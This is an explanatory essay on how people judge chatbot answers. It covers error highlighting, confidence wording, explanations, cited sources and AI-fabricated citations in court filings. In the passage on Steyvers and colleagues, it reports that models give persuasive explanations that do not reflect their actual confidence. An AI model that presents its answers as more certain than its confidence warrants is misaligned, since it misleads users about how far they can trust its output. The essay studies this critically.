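There was at least one exception. *How Google's Gemini Double-Check Tool Fights AI Hallucinations*, a blog guide from The Day After AI, reports that the check could run automatically on a teenager's first factual question.

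Making the check optional also spared people who didn't want it the wait and the false alarms, and those who asked for it were probably willing to read the result. If the results on cancer drugs are typical, a check on every answer would have coloured a lot of correct text orange. Google doesn't appear to have published figures on how often people used the button or what they did after seeing the colours.

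In late May 2026, Google's help centre still listed a page on how to "double-check responses". By October, that page had become *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which mentions neither the button nor the colours. In November, Google's index of help pages listed only the new title, although the heading above it still began with "Double-check". Google more likely withdrew the feature than left it out of the help pages while it still worked.

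Gemini now provides a "Sources" button on some answers, which opens a panel of related links, so the user no longer has to request a separate check to get a link. But the new help page doesn't describe anything like the orange mark, which could flag a particular statement that the search had found no support for.

### Colours in an AI search tool

An early experiment shows how much highlights can help under good conditions. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between two cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length.

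In the first experiment, 90 people used either ordinary web search or an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5. The AI users took about half as long and did equally well on routine comparisons. But on the last comparison, the tool often gave one car's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down, and only 47% of the AI users chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search. The AI users still rated their tool as reliable as the other group rated ordinary search.

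The second experiment added colours. All 120 participants used the same AI tool, this time built on GPT-3 because the researchers needed the probability the model had assigned to each number. One group saw no colours. Another saw numbers in red if their probability was 50% or less and in green if it was higher. A third saw only the red marks. On the two routine comparisons, all three groups were highly accurate. On the comparison where the tool tended to be wrong, accuracy was 26% without colours, 58% with red and green, and 53% with red alone.

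With the colours, people checked wrong answers more than twice as often as right ones. Some participants asked the tool for the whole comparison in a single query, so they could simply accept its answer. Without colours, 2 of 19 such participants asked a meaningful follow-up question, whether the answer was right or wrong. With colours, 5 of 24 did so on a routine comparison, which the tool got right, and 15 of 31 on the difficult one, which it got wrong. Their ratings of the tool's reliability didn't change significantly, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the benefit.

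The conditions were unusually favourable because Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last comparison. Errors were therefore likely to be highlighted in red, correct numbers mostly were not, and anyone who asked again would get accurate information. In a real product, some errors would be green and a second query might repeat the mistake. Even in the experiment, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

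### Highlights that don't single out errors

A newer experiment tested marks that a model produced without such help and found no benefit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them right and four wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before accepting or rejecting each answer.

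One group saw no sign of uncertainty. A second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. The fourth saw the words highlighted in red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
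| None | 83% | 52% | 31 points | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 22 points | 62% |
| Scored reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 30 points | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 31 points | 65% |

The highlighted words raised overall acceptance of answers from 67% to 73%, a statistically significant increase. Acceptance of right and wrong answers rose by about the same amount, so people became no better at telling them apart. People shown a single score seemed to become worse at this, but that may be due to chance, because the test for differences between the displays was not significant.

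Marks meant to show doubt made people more accepting, possibly because the model was overconfident, so most words in a wrong answer looked safe. Villavicencio and colleagues also balanced the questions for both correctness and amount of uncertainty. If that made wrong answers look no more uncertain than right ones, the highlights gave participants little useful information. The experiment is therefore good evidence against showing raw word probabilities, but weak evidence against highlighting in general.

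People who saw the scored reasoning steps searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They also targeted their searches better, searching on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. Their final answers were no more accurate, perhaps because the questions were hard even for people who searched. One participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right.

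Highlights that don't signal uncertainty can also mislead readers. In *HoT* (2025), short for "highlighted chain of thought", a model highlights facts in the question and the places where its answer uses them. The highlights helped people recognise right answers but also tended to make them believe wrong answers were right. To reduce this problem, the researchers had a second model rate each highlight. It gave a low rating to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. Fading the low-rated highlights might help, but 73% of the highlights in wrong answers got the top rating and would stay bright.

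### What to mark

A word can be improbable without being wrong. A programmer might call a variable "total", "sum" or "result", and if all three are plausible, a model will give each a fairly low probability. Highlighting the chosen name would draw attention to a harmless choice of wording. Semantic entropy avoids a similar problem by grouping answers that mean the same thing.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of highlighting AI-suggested code with 30 programmers. The programmers saw the suggestions with no highlights, with the least probable pieces highlighted, or with highlights on the pieces a separate model predicted a programmer would edit. Highlighting the likely edits led to faster work and more targeted changes, and it worked better than highlighting by probability.

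The lesson for highlighting tools is to predict what the user needs to fix. It should apply to prose as well as code, though the study doesn't show that. Programmers can run their code to see whether it works, but a model that learns from readers' corrections to medical answers would learn only about the errors readers notice, so it might leave the most convincing ones unmarked.

Highlighting can also show what kind of error the detector suspects. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, used separate colours for statements that contradicted the source documents and statements that the documents didn't support. Google marked both in orange. Twelve people answered quiz questions about a fictional company using AI answers, many of which contained planted errors, and could open the company's documents to check.

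| Display | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspected errors | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for the two kinds | 87.5% |
| Separate colours with short explanations | 86.9% |

Participants did clearly better with any of the three kinds of highlighting than with none. Separate colours improved results further than one colour did, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17), and participants with separate colours took about 11% longer. Adding explanations produced no measurable gain. Participants opened the documents about 12 times per 20 tasks with separate colours alone and 9 times when they also had explanations. The evidence for this difference is weak, but some participants wrote that the explanations let them answer immediately or served as excerpts from the source.

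The highlighter in this experiment was far better than most real ones. GPT-5 both planted the errors and searched for them. It caught all 104 faulty sentences and wrongly flagged 19 of 501 correct ones. Artificial errors are usually easier to detect than natural ones, so the results show what a nearly perfect highlighter could do for people who have the right document.

### What people prefer

Participants in that study ranked displays with more information as more useful. They put the explanations first, although the explanations hadn't measurably improved their answers. A company that chose a design by asking users what they liked might therefore add features that don't help them.

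Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) relied on such ratings in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*. They showed 104 employees of IBM, the researchers' own employer, an answer about Beyoncé's films that was about half wrong. Participants saw the answer first without marks and then marked in six different ways. Some versions coloured every word or phrase on a scale from red to green, some highlighted only the doubtful parts, and others showed numerical scores. Participants most liked the version that coloured every phrase.

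Average trust in the AI was 2.6 out of 7 for the plain answer and between 3.2 and 3.6 with the marks. Higher trust can be reasonable even when half the answer is marked as wrong, because people were rating the system rather than the answer, and a system that marks its own mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't. The 17 people who had first thought the answer fairly accurate lowered their trust, while the other 87 raised it.

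Do and colleagues see the ratings' movement towards the middle as evidence of calibration. But some movement would be expected anyway, because people who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a less extreme one later. The researchers also wrote the marks by hand, so every score was accurate, and they used only one answer. The study can't show whether the marks would help people accept right statements and reject wrong ones.

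### When the highlighter is wrong

Highlighting the exact words that are wrong remains difficult. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) presents 6,461 test examples from six kinds of writing, including summaries, biographies and translations, and concludes that the field needs methods more sensitive to subtle errors. A highlighter in a product will therefore miss some errors and mark some correct text.

To measure the harm from wrong highlights, Kamei and colleagues gave their participants 20 more tasks after the main experiment and deliberately reversed the labels in ten of them. People got 79% of the quiz questions right with reversed labels and 90% with normal ones, even though the instructions said that the highlights were only cues and not necessarily errors. The 79% is close to the 78% that people had scored with no highlights, so the wrong marks may have cancelled the benefit without making people worse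 off. But the comparison is rough, because the questions differed and this test always came last. Reversing the labels also creates both missed errors and false alarms, so we can't tell from this test which did more harm.

A missed error is dangerous because the reader may take the absence of a warning as approval. The harm depends on how many errors she would have caught alone. Suppose a reader catches 20% of false statements without help. With a highlighter, she checks everything it flags, finds the errors there, and trusts the rest. She now catches only the errors it flags, so she does better if its recall, the share of errors it flags, is above 20%. An expert who catches 80% alone and adopts the same habit does worse unless recall is above 80%. A highlighter that misses nearly half of all errors, as HaluGate's detector does, would help the first reader and harm the second. The expert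 could avoid the loss by continuing to read the unmarked text carefully, but she would save less time.

Green marks probably make this worse, since they indicate that a statement has passed a check. In the car experiment, red marks alone worked nearly as well as red and green together, which is some reason to leave green out. But with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Green marks also distinguish statements that passed from statements that nobody checked, which look the same when only errors are marked. A product could instead use a neutral mark, such as a grey "not checked" label, for tables and anything else the detector skips.

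False alarms take up users' time at first, and many people expect users to learn to ignore the highlights eventually. None of these experiments tested whether they do. The car buyers made three decisions and the people with medical questions made eight, which is too few to learn much about a highlighter's reliability. Kamei and colleagues' participants did many more tasks, but with a detector that rarely raised false alarms.

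Ignoring a bad highlighter is sometimes the right response. If a check takes one minute and an unnoticed error would waste ten, looking up a flagged statement is worthwhile only when more than 10% of flags are correct. A Gemini user who learned from the cancer drug answers to ignore orange highlights would have missed no errors in the statements that the researchers assessed. A wrong drug dose could do far more harm than wasting ten minutes, so flags on doses might be worth checking even if only 2% of them are correct.

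The habit of ignoring highlights becomes a problem when the highlighter improves or the subject changes. Someone who has seen 50 useless orange marks on well-documented medicines may dismiss the first useful one on a rare drug because it looks the same. The programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study asked for explanations of the highlights and control over the threshold. Either might help. With explanations, a user could see why this mark differs from the last one. With control over the threshold, she could ask for fewer marks instead of ignoring them all, though she couldn't see which errors a higher threshold left unmarked.

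## Experiments with confidence, explanations and cited sources

Most chatbot answers come without flags or coloured highlights, so people have to judge them by tone, reasoning and cited sources. In experiments, people who judged answers by the text alone did little better than chance. Explanations mainly made people accept more answers, especially right ones. Relevant sources worked better. People who had them accepted fewer wrong answers, although most never opened a link.

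### How sure the model is and how sure people are

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to an answer. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

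In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 questions with a model's answers and its usual explanations, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. They couldn't see the model's confidence. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

One measure of the results was calibration error. The researchers sorted the estimates into bins, such as all those near 90%, and compared the average estimate in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

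calibration error = Σ (share of estimates in the bin) × |average estimate − share right|

If people rate a set of answers as 90% likely to be right and 60% of the answers are right, the gap for that bin is 30 points. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the average gap was about 29 points, whether or not people thought they knew the subject. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from people overestimating the model.

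The other measure was AUROC, here the chance that a random right answer received more confidence than a random wrong one.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about errors that was missing from the explanations. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Companies train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has already written an answer may also tend to continue with text that supports it.

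### Wording that matches the model's confidence

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each explanation came in three lengths, and the shortest gave no reasons. The 179 participants' confidence closely followed the wording. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence.

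*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) also found that wording has a large effect on reliance. Only 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I am sure it's". Confident wording is therefore risky if it is unrelated to accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the wording already matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model gave a low probability. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment.

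This is a reasonable simulation because the researchers varied the wording independently of the model's confidence. But nobody used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Users of such a product might learn to take its expressions of uncertainty more seriously, or might stop noticing them. The benefit also depends on the model's confidence, which was lower for a right answer than for a wrong one about a quarter of the time.

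### "I'm not sure, but"

An earlier experiment tested expressions of doubt on people who could check the answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of them were wrong.

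One group saw first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", in half of the AI's answers. Another saw impersonal ones, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". A third group saw answers with no expressions of doubt, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone could search the web. In the table, "accepted" means that a person's final answer matched the AI's, even if the person never saw the AI's answer.

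| Answers seen | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed to this group | 89% | 67% | 22 points |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89% | 48% | 41 points |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92% | 56% | 36 points |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83% | 52% | 31 points |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 95% | 67% | 28 points |
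| No AI | 78% | 35% | 43 points |

The researchers chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so the doubt gave no information about which were wrong. Yet the first-person group was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the group that saw no doubt, even on answers that expressed no doubt. This is probably because doubt made people check answers by searching the web, which can show whether an answer is right. People in the first-person group reported searching for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others.

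Overall, people gave the right answer 73% of the time when the AI expressed doubt in the first person and 64% of the time when it expressed none, a significant difference. The improvement with impersonal doubt was smaller and not significant. These results come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the study's main findings.

People without the AI did best, at 74%, and took less time. This result is weak evidence about current products, since this AI was wrong half the time. A company might still hesitate to have its AI express doubt in the first person, because people who saw such doubt were less willing to use the system, averaging 2.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3 for people who saw none.

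### What explanations add

Kim also led a later, preregistered experiment on explanations and sources, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The 308 American participants each received eight factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the sources were three links from the AI search engine Perplexity. Participants could open the links but not search the web.

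| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 5 points |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the questions were deceptive. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

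When answers cited no sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by 5. It also made people more confident in both kinds of answer and less curious. For wrong answers without sources, the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed the mistake, fell from 65% to 28%.

Palod and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation in May 2026. They gave five groups of 25 high school graduates eight problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve. The AI answered half of the problems correctly, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

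One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace that the model DeepSeek R1 wrote before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The remaining groups saw explanations that another model wrote afterwards, with reasons either for the answer or both for and against it.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
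| Argument for | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with every kind of explanation than with none, and the full reasoning trace helped as much as arguments for and against the answer. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation, at 47%, compared with 41% to 44% for the other groups. These figures don't support the sharp contrast in the paper's conclusion, which is that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right from wrong.

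The one advantage of the two-sided arguments was that people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often. That would matter if accepting a wrong answer were much worse than rejecting a right one. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so even the difference between 6 and 21 points could be due to chance.

The two experiments' results are more similar than their conclusions. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points in one experiment and 14 in the other, and acceptance of wrong answers by 5 and 4 points respectively. Such explanations seem mostly persuasive and perhaps slightly informative. Neither study firmly establishes that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

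People's ratings of helpfulness are a poor way to choose between explanations. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study rated the argument for the answer helpful 83% of the time and the full trace only 57%, although discrimination was at least as good with the trace. When participants found a trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were right, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful. They rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

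### What sources add

In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, adding sources to answers that had no explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, as a trust signal should. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. But the researchers had checked the links and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of links in real products.

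Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time and accepted the wrong one the other 63%. Those who had links but didn't open them were right 24% of the time, and people without links were right 20% of the time. People who opened links may have been more careful anyway, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of opening them.

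Whether it is better to show sources alone or sources with an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. At the acceptance rates in this experiment, sources alone lead to more correct final answers if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, people would reach the correct answer 74% of the time with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer were about seven times as bad as rejecting a right one. These estimates assume that people would respond to ordinary questions as they did to deceptive ones.

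A citation might also impress people who never check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw citations to random pages that the software had found for other people's questions.

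Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, or only about 0.13 points. Ding and colleagues write that citations increased trust even when they were random, but they don't report a direct test of random citations against no citations, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Their analysis also appears to treat ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes small effects look more certain than they are.

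Participants checked citations on only 10% of the answers that had them, even though they only had to hover over a number to see the web address. They trusted the answers they checked less, but this doesn't show that checking reduced trust, since they may have checked because they already had doubts. Seeing a random citation didn't noticeably lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

The study measured trust without recording whether each answer was right. It therefore can't show whether citations led people to accept more errors, or whether the extra trust in answers with relevant citations was justified.

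### More caution without better judgement

Bo and colleagues tested three measures in one experiment: a reminder to verify advice, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that guided people towards an answer without stating it. They conclude that all three reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance (using good advice and rejecting bad advice). The exception was the reminder, which improved appropriate reliance on logic questions.

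The guidance without a stated answer helped people stick to their own answers when the advice was worse. But they took significantly longer to use it and lost some of the benefit of good advice. In some cases, their confidence also rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice. Users' confidence is therefore a poor test of whether such a measure has worked.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, explains how people can become more cautious without judging any better. Suppose a person gives every answer a plausibility score and accepts it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average is 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. In this example, a warning raises the person's threshold but does not change either curve.

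| Threshold | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions if half the answers are right | Good decisions if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 67% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 67% | 53% |

As the threshold rises, overreliance drops from 50% to 16%, but the person has learned nothing about which answers are wrong. The extra caution does no net harm in an experiment where half the answers are wrong, but with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the share of good decisions falls from 81% to 53%.

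To improve users' judgement, a signal has to increase the difference between the scores they give right answers and the scores they give wrong ones. An expression of doubt that appears mostly on wrong answers could do this by lowering the scores of those answers. A source that contradicts a wrong answer could have the same effect.

### What users say they do

Outside experiments, many users say they adjust their trust to the situation. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always checked the output, 51% said they checked selectively and 11% said they never did. A quarter described checking according to the consequences of an error, and they were stricter about university essays and work than about general knowledge.

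One participant said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but gave a figure of 70% to 80% for when the information had to be correct. It is sensible to rely on a chatbot more when mistakes matter less, but odd to describe this as greater trust, because the chatbot doesn't become more accurate when the user cares less. The stakes should instead change how sure the user needs to be before acting. Someone who thinks an answer has an 80% chance of being right can reasonably accept it for a pub quiz and check it for an essay.

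Adjusting trust by subject is closer to calibration if the user knows which subjects the model is good at. Some participants said they were most careful with subjects they knew nothing about. This protects them from errors they couldn't spot, but the model may make most of its mistakes in other subjects.

About half of the participants said that hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss. Ryser and colleagues interpret the answers as evidence that people recalibrate their trust instead of losing it altogether. But at least two participants who reported a significant loss probably lost their trust during the survey, when they saw its example of a hallucination. A one-time survey also can't show whether participants later relied on chatbots less, or whether they rejected more wrong answers than right ones.

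Self-reports are good evidence of people's reasons and wishes but much weaker evidence of accuracy, because people can't report errors they failed to notice. In the survey, a fifth of the participants wanted chatbots to cite sources consistently, 16% wanted clear warnings about uncertainty, and some asked for a confidence score. The 18% who said they had never experienced a hallucination may have received none, or may have believed all the ones they received.

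People also misreport what they do. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they always checked the output but also admitted accepting summaries uncritically. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment, people said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers, depending on the group, on their own reading of the linked sources, but they opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some of the gap may come from people who counted reading a link's title as reading the source.

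Ryser and colleagues recommend that users rely partly on intuition, especially when they can't check an answer. Steyvers and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because when people judged unfamiliar material from the text alone, their confidence was higher for the right answer only about 59% of the time. Intuition may work better for experts, whose feeling that something is wrong usually rests on knowledge that beginners lack.

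### When people judged answers better

People did better when the signal appeared mainly on wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. One of Theta's contradictory explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half.

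People accepted 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations and 70% of those with self-contradictory ones. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so the three questions with contradictions may have differed in other ways. Even 70% is high for mistakes that a careful reader could catch without outside knowledge. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which would help readers who skim.

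Expressions of doubt that don't track errors can still help if people can easily check the answer. In the 2024 experiment they were random, but people could look up the answer, and many did. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study couldn't look anything up. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they often didn't know the right one, so their final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time.

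Checking sources also takes time, even when they are linked. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, people who opened a source spent an average of 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who had sources but didn't open them. Someone with dozens of answers to get through may reasonably decide not to check most of them.

The effect of an explanation may depend on what the user already knows. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time with no explanation and 62% with arguments for and against. Those who thought they might solve the problem given more time judged it correctly 47% of the time with no explanation and 64% with both sides. The groups were small, but a well-written argument against a right answer could plausibly unsettle someone who already knew it, while giving someone with partial knowledge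 material to reason from.

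## False citations in courts and published reports

Court filings offer a real-world test of trust measures, because anyone can look up a cited case and a lawyer who cites a false one may be fined or lose the client. Judges have responded to AI errors by requiring disclosure of AI use, proof of checking, or both. Disclosure helps mainly when it prompts someone to check the citations, since checking is what finds the errors.

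### From one case to more than 2,000

The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the fake decisions instead of correcting them.

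Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had recorded 1,455 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings worldwide by 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. One of these lawyers was a federal prosecutor, whom the court in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) publicly reprimanded for an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations and misstated rulings.

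The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, which is plausible, but the latest figures are probably too low. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of the 879 cases added since 17 May date from after that day. The rest would be older decisions that Charlotin found late, and more decisions from this autumn will probably turn up later too.

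The errors may also have become harder to notice. Jennifer Elrod, chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, writes in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) that they now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Judges can tell something is wrong when they can't find a cited case, but they won't notice that a real case has been misdescribed until someone reads it.

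These counts aren't enough to calculate an error rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that they include only people who got caught and whose court reported it. Nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many citations those filings contained. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". He may be right, and since he has developed a citation checker, he has no commercial reason to play the problem down. But if courts catch and report only one faulty filing in ten, there have been more than 20,000.

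### A brief drafted in CoCounsel

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerns Steven Howe, a lawyer who had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. The court had authorised him to represent John Farris, who was appealing against a sentencing enhancement for his leading role in drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, the AI platform of the legal research service Westlaw, to produce the first draft of a brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. He repeated the process for a second brief.

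Three months before Howe's office acquired CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters (2025), which owns Westlaw, said all its products carry guidance to have a human verify AI-generated results. So Howe or his staff had presumably seen a general warning, though the court's opinion doesn't mention one. Howe told the court he was not familiar with the program.

All the citations that the judges questioned led to real authorities. But three direct quotations didn't appear in the sources, and the briefs misrepresented two earlier decisions:

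- In *United States v. Washington*, according to the main brief, the court had reversed an enhancement like the one Farris received. It had upheld it.
- In *United States v. Anthony*, according to the briefs, the court had removed an enhancement because there was no evidence that the defendant supervised anyone. In fact, he had conceded that he did, and the court removed the enhancement over a narrow question of counting that was irrelevant to Farris.

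The main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", accidentally disclosed the use of AI and first made the judges suspicious, but they had to read the sources to find out which citations were wrong. They then ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether he had used AI and how he had checked the citations. He admitted that he had not adequately reviewed the draft. Lawyers can't easily refuse to answer such questions. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the same court ruled in a case earlier in 2026 that attorney-client privilege doesn't protect a lawyer's cite-checking procedures.

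The court removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal, and referred him to its chief judge for possible disciplinary proceedings. It also sent its opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

The judges said they appreciated Howe's candour, which can reduce a penalty. In *Fletcher*, the court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements from one reply brief. The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and didn't mention AI. The court fined her $2,500, and Elrod wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. Once a court is suspicious, admitting to AI use may bring a lighter penalty than hiding it, even though volunteering it tends to lower trust.

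Like any general warning, CoCounsel's guidance couldn't identify the three false quotations for Howe. The *Farris* case still doesn't prove that the guidance is useless, because lawyers who follow such guidance and correct their drafts never appear in opinions like this one.

### Rules on disclosure and checking

Lawyers already have a duty not to mislead courts, with or without AI, but some courts have considered requiring a written statement as well. After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit proposed a rule that combined disclosure with certification. Many of the 13 comments it received argued that existing rules were enough, and the court decided to issue a reminder instead. UNC Law Library reports that Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. Individual judges can also set requirements.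 In 2023, Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ordered lawyers who used AI to disclose it and to certify that they had verified every citation.

| Rule | What the filer must state | Does it cover errors made without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing federal rules | Nothing extra, but the filer is responsible for accuracy | Yes |
| Fifth Circuit's proposal (not adopted) | Either that they used no generative AI, or that a human checked its text | No |
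| Judge Baylson's order | That they used AI and have verified every citation | Only in filings that used AI |
| Florida's rule | That the authorities exist and are accurately cited | Yes |

Disclosure helps a judge choose which filings to examine closely, but it helps less as more lawyers use AI. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If 900 of 1,000 briefs disclose AI use and 20 of those contain false citations, a clerk who checks only the briefs with disclosures must still check 900 to find the 20.

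Certification is more directly useful because it concerns checking, which is the step that finds errors. A lawyer can sign without checking, but the form is at least a reminder when filing, and lawyers who have signed it can't easily claim they were unfamiliar with the software. Florida's version also avoids arguments over whether a spelling tool or a search engine counts as AI.

There is no good evidence that any of these rules reduces errors. General duties and well-publicised fines didn't stop the number of cases from growing after 2023, and in February 2026 Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". The decline reported since then began before Florida changed its rules. A court could test a rule by running a citation checker on random samples of filings from before and after it took effect, along with filings from a similar court without the rule. This would also catch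 errors that judges had missed and show what share of filings contain errors.

### How a citation checker works

A citation checker is a groundedness check whose source documents are court decisions. It works in three steps.

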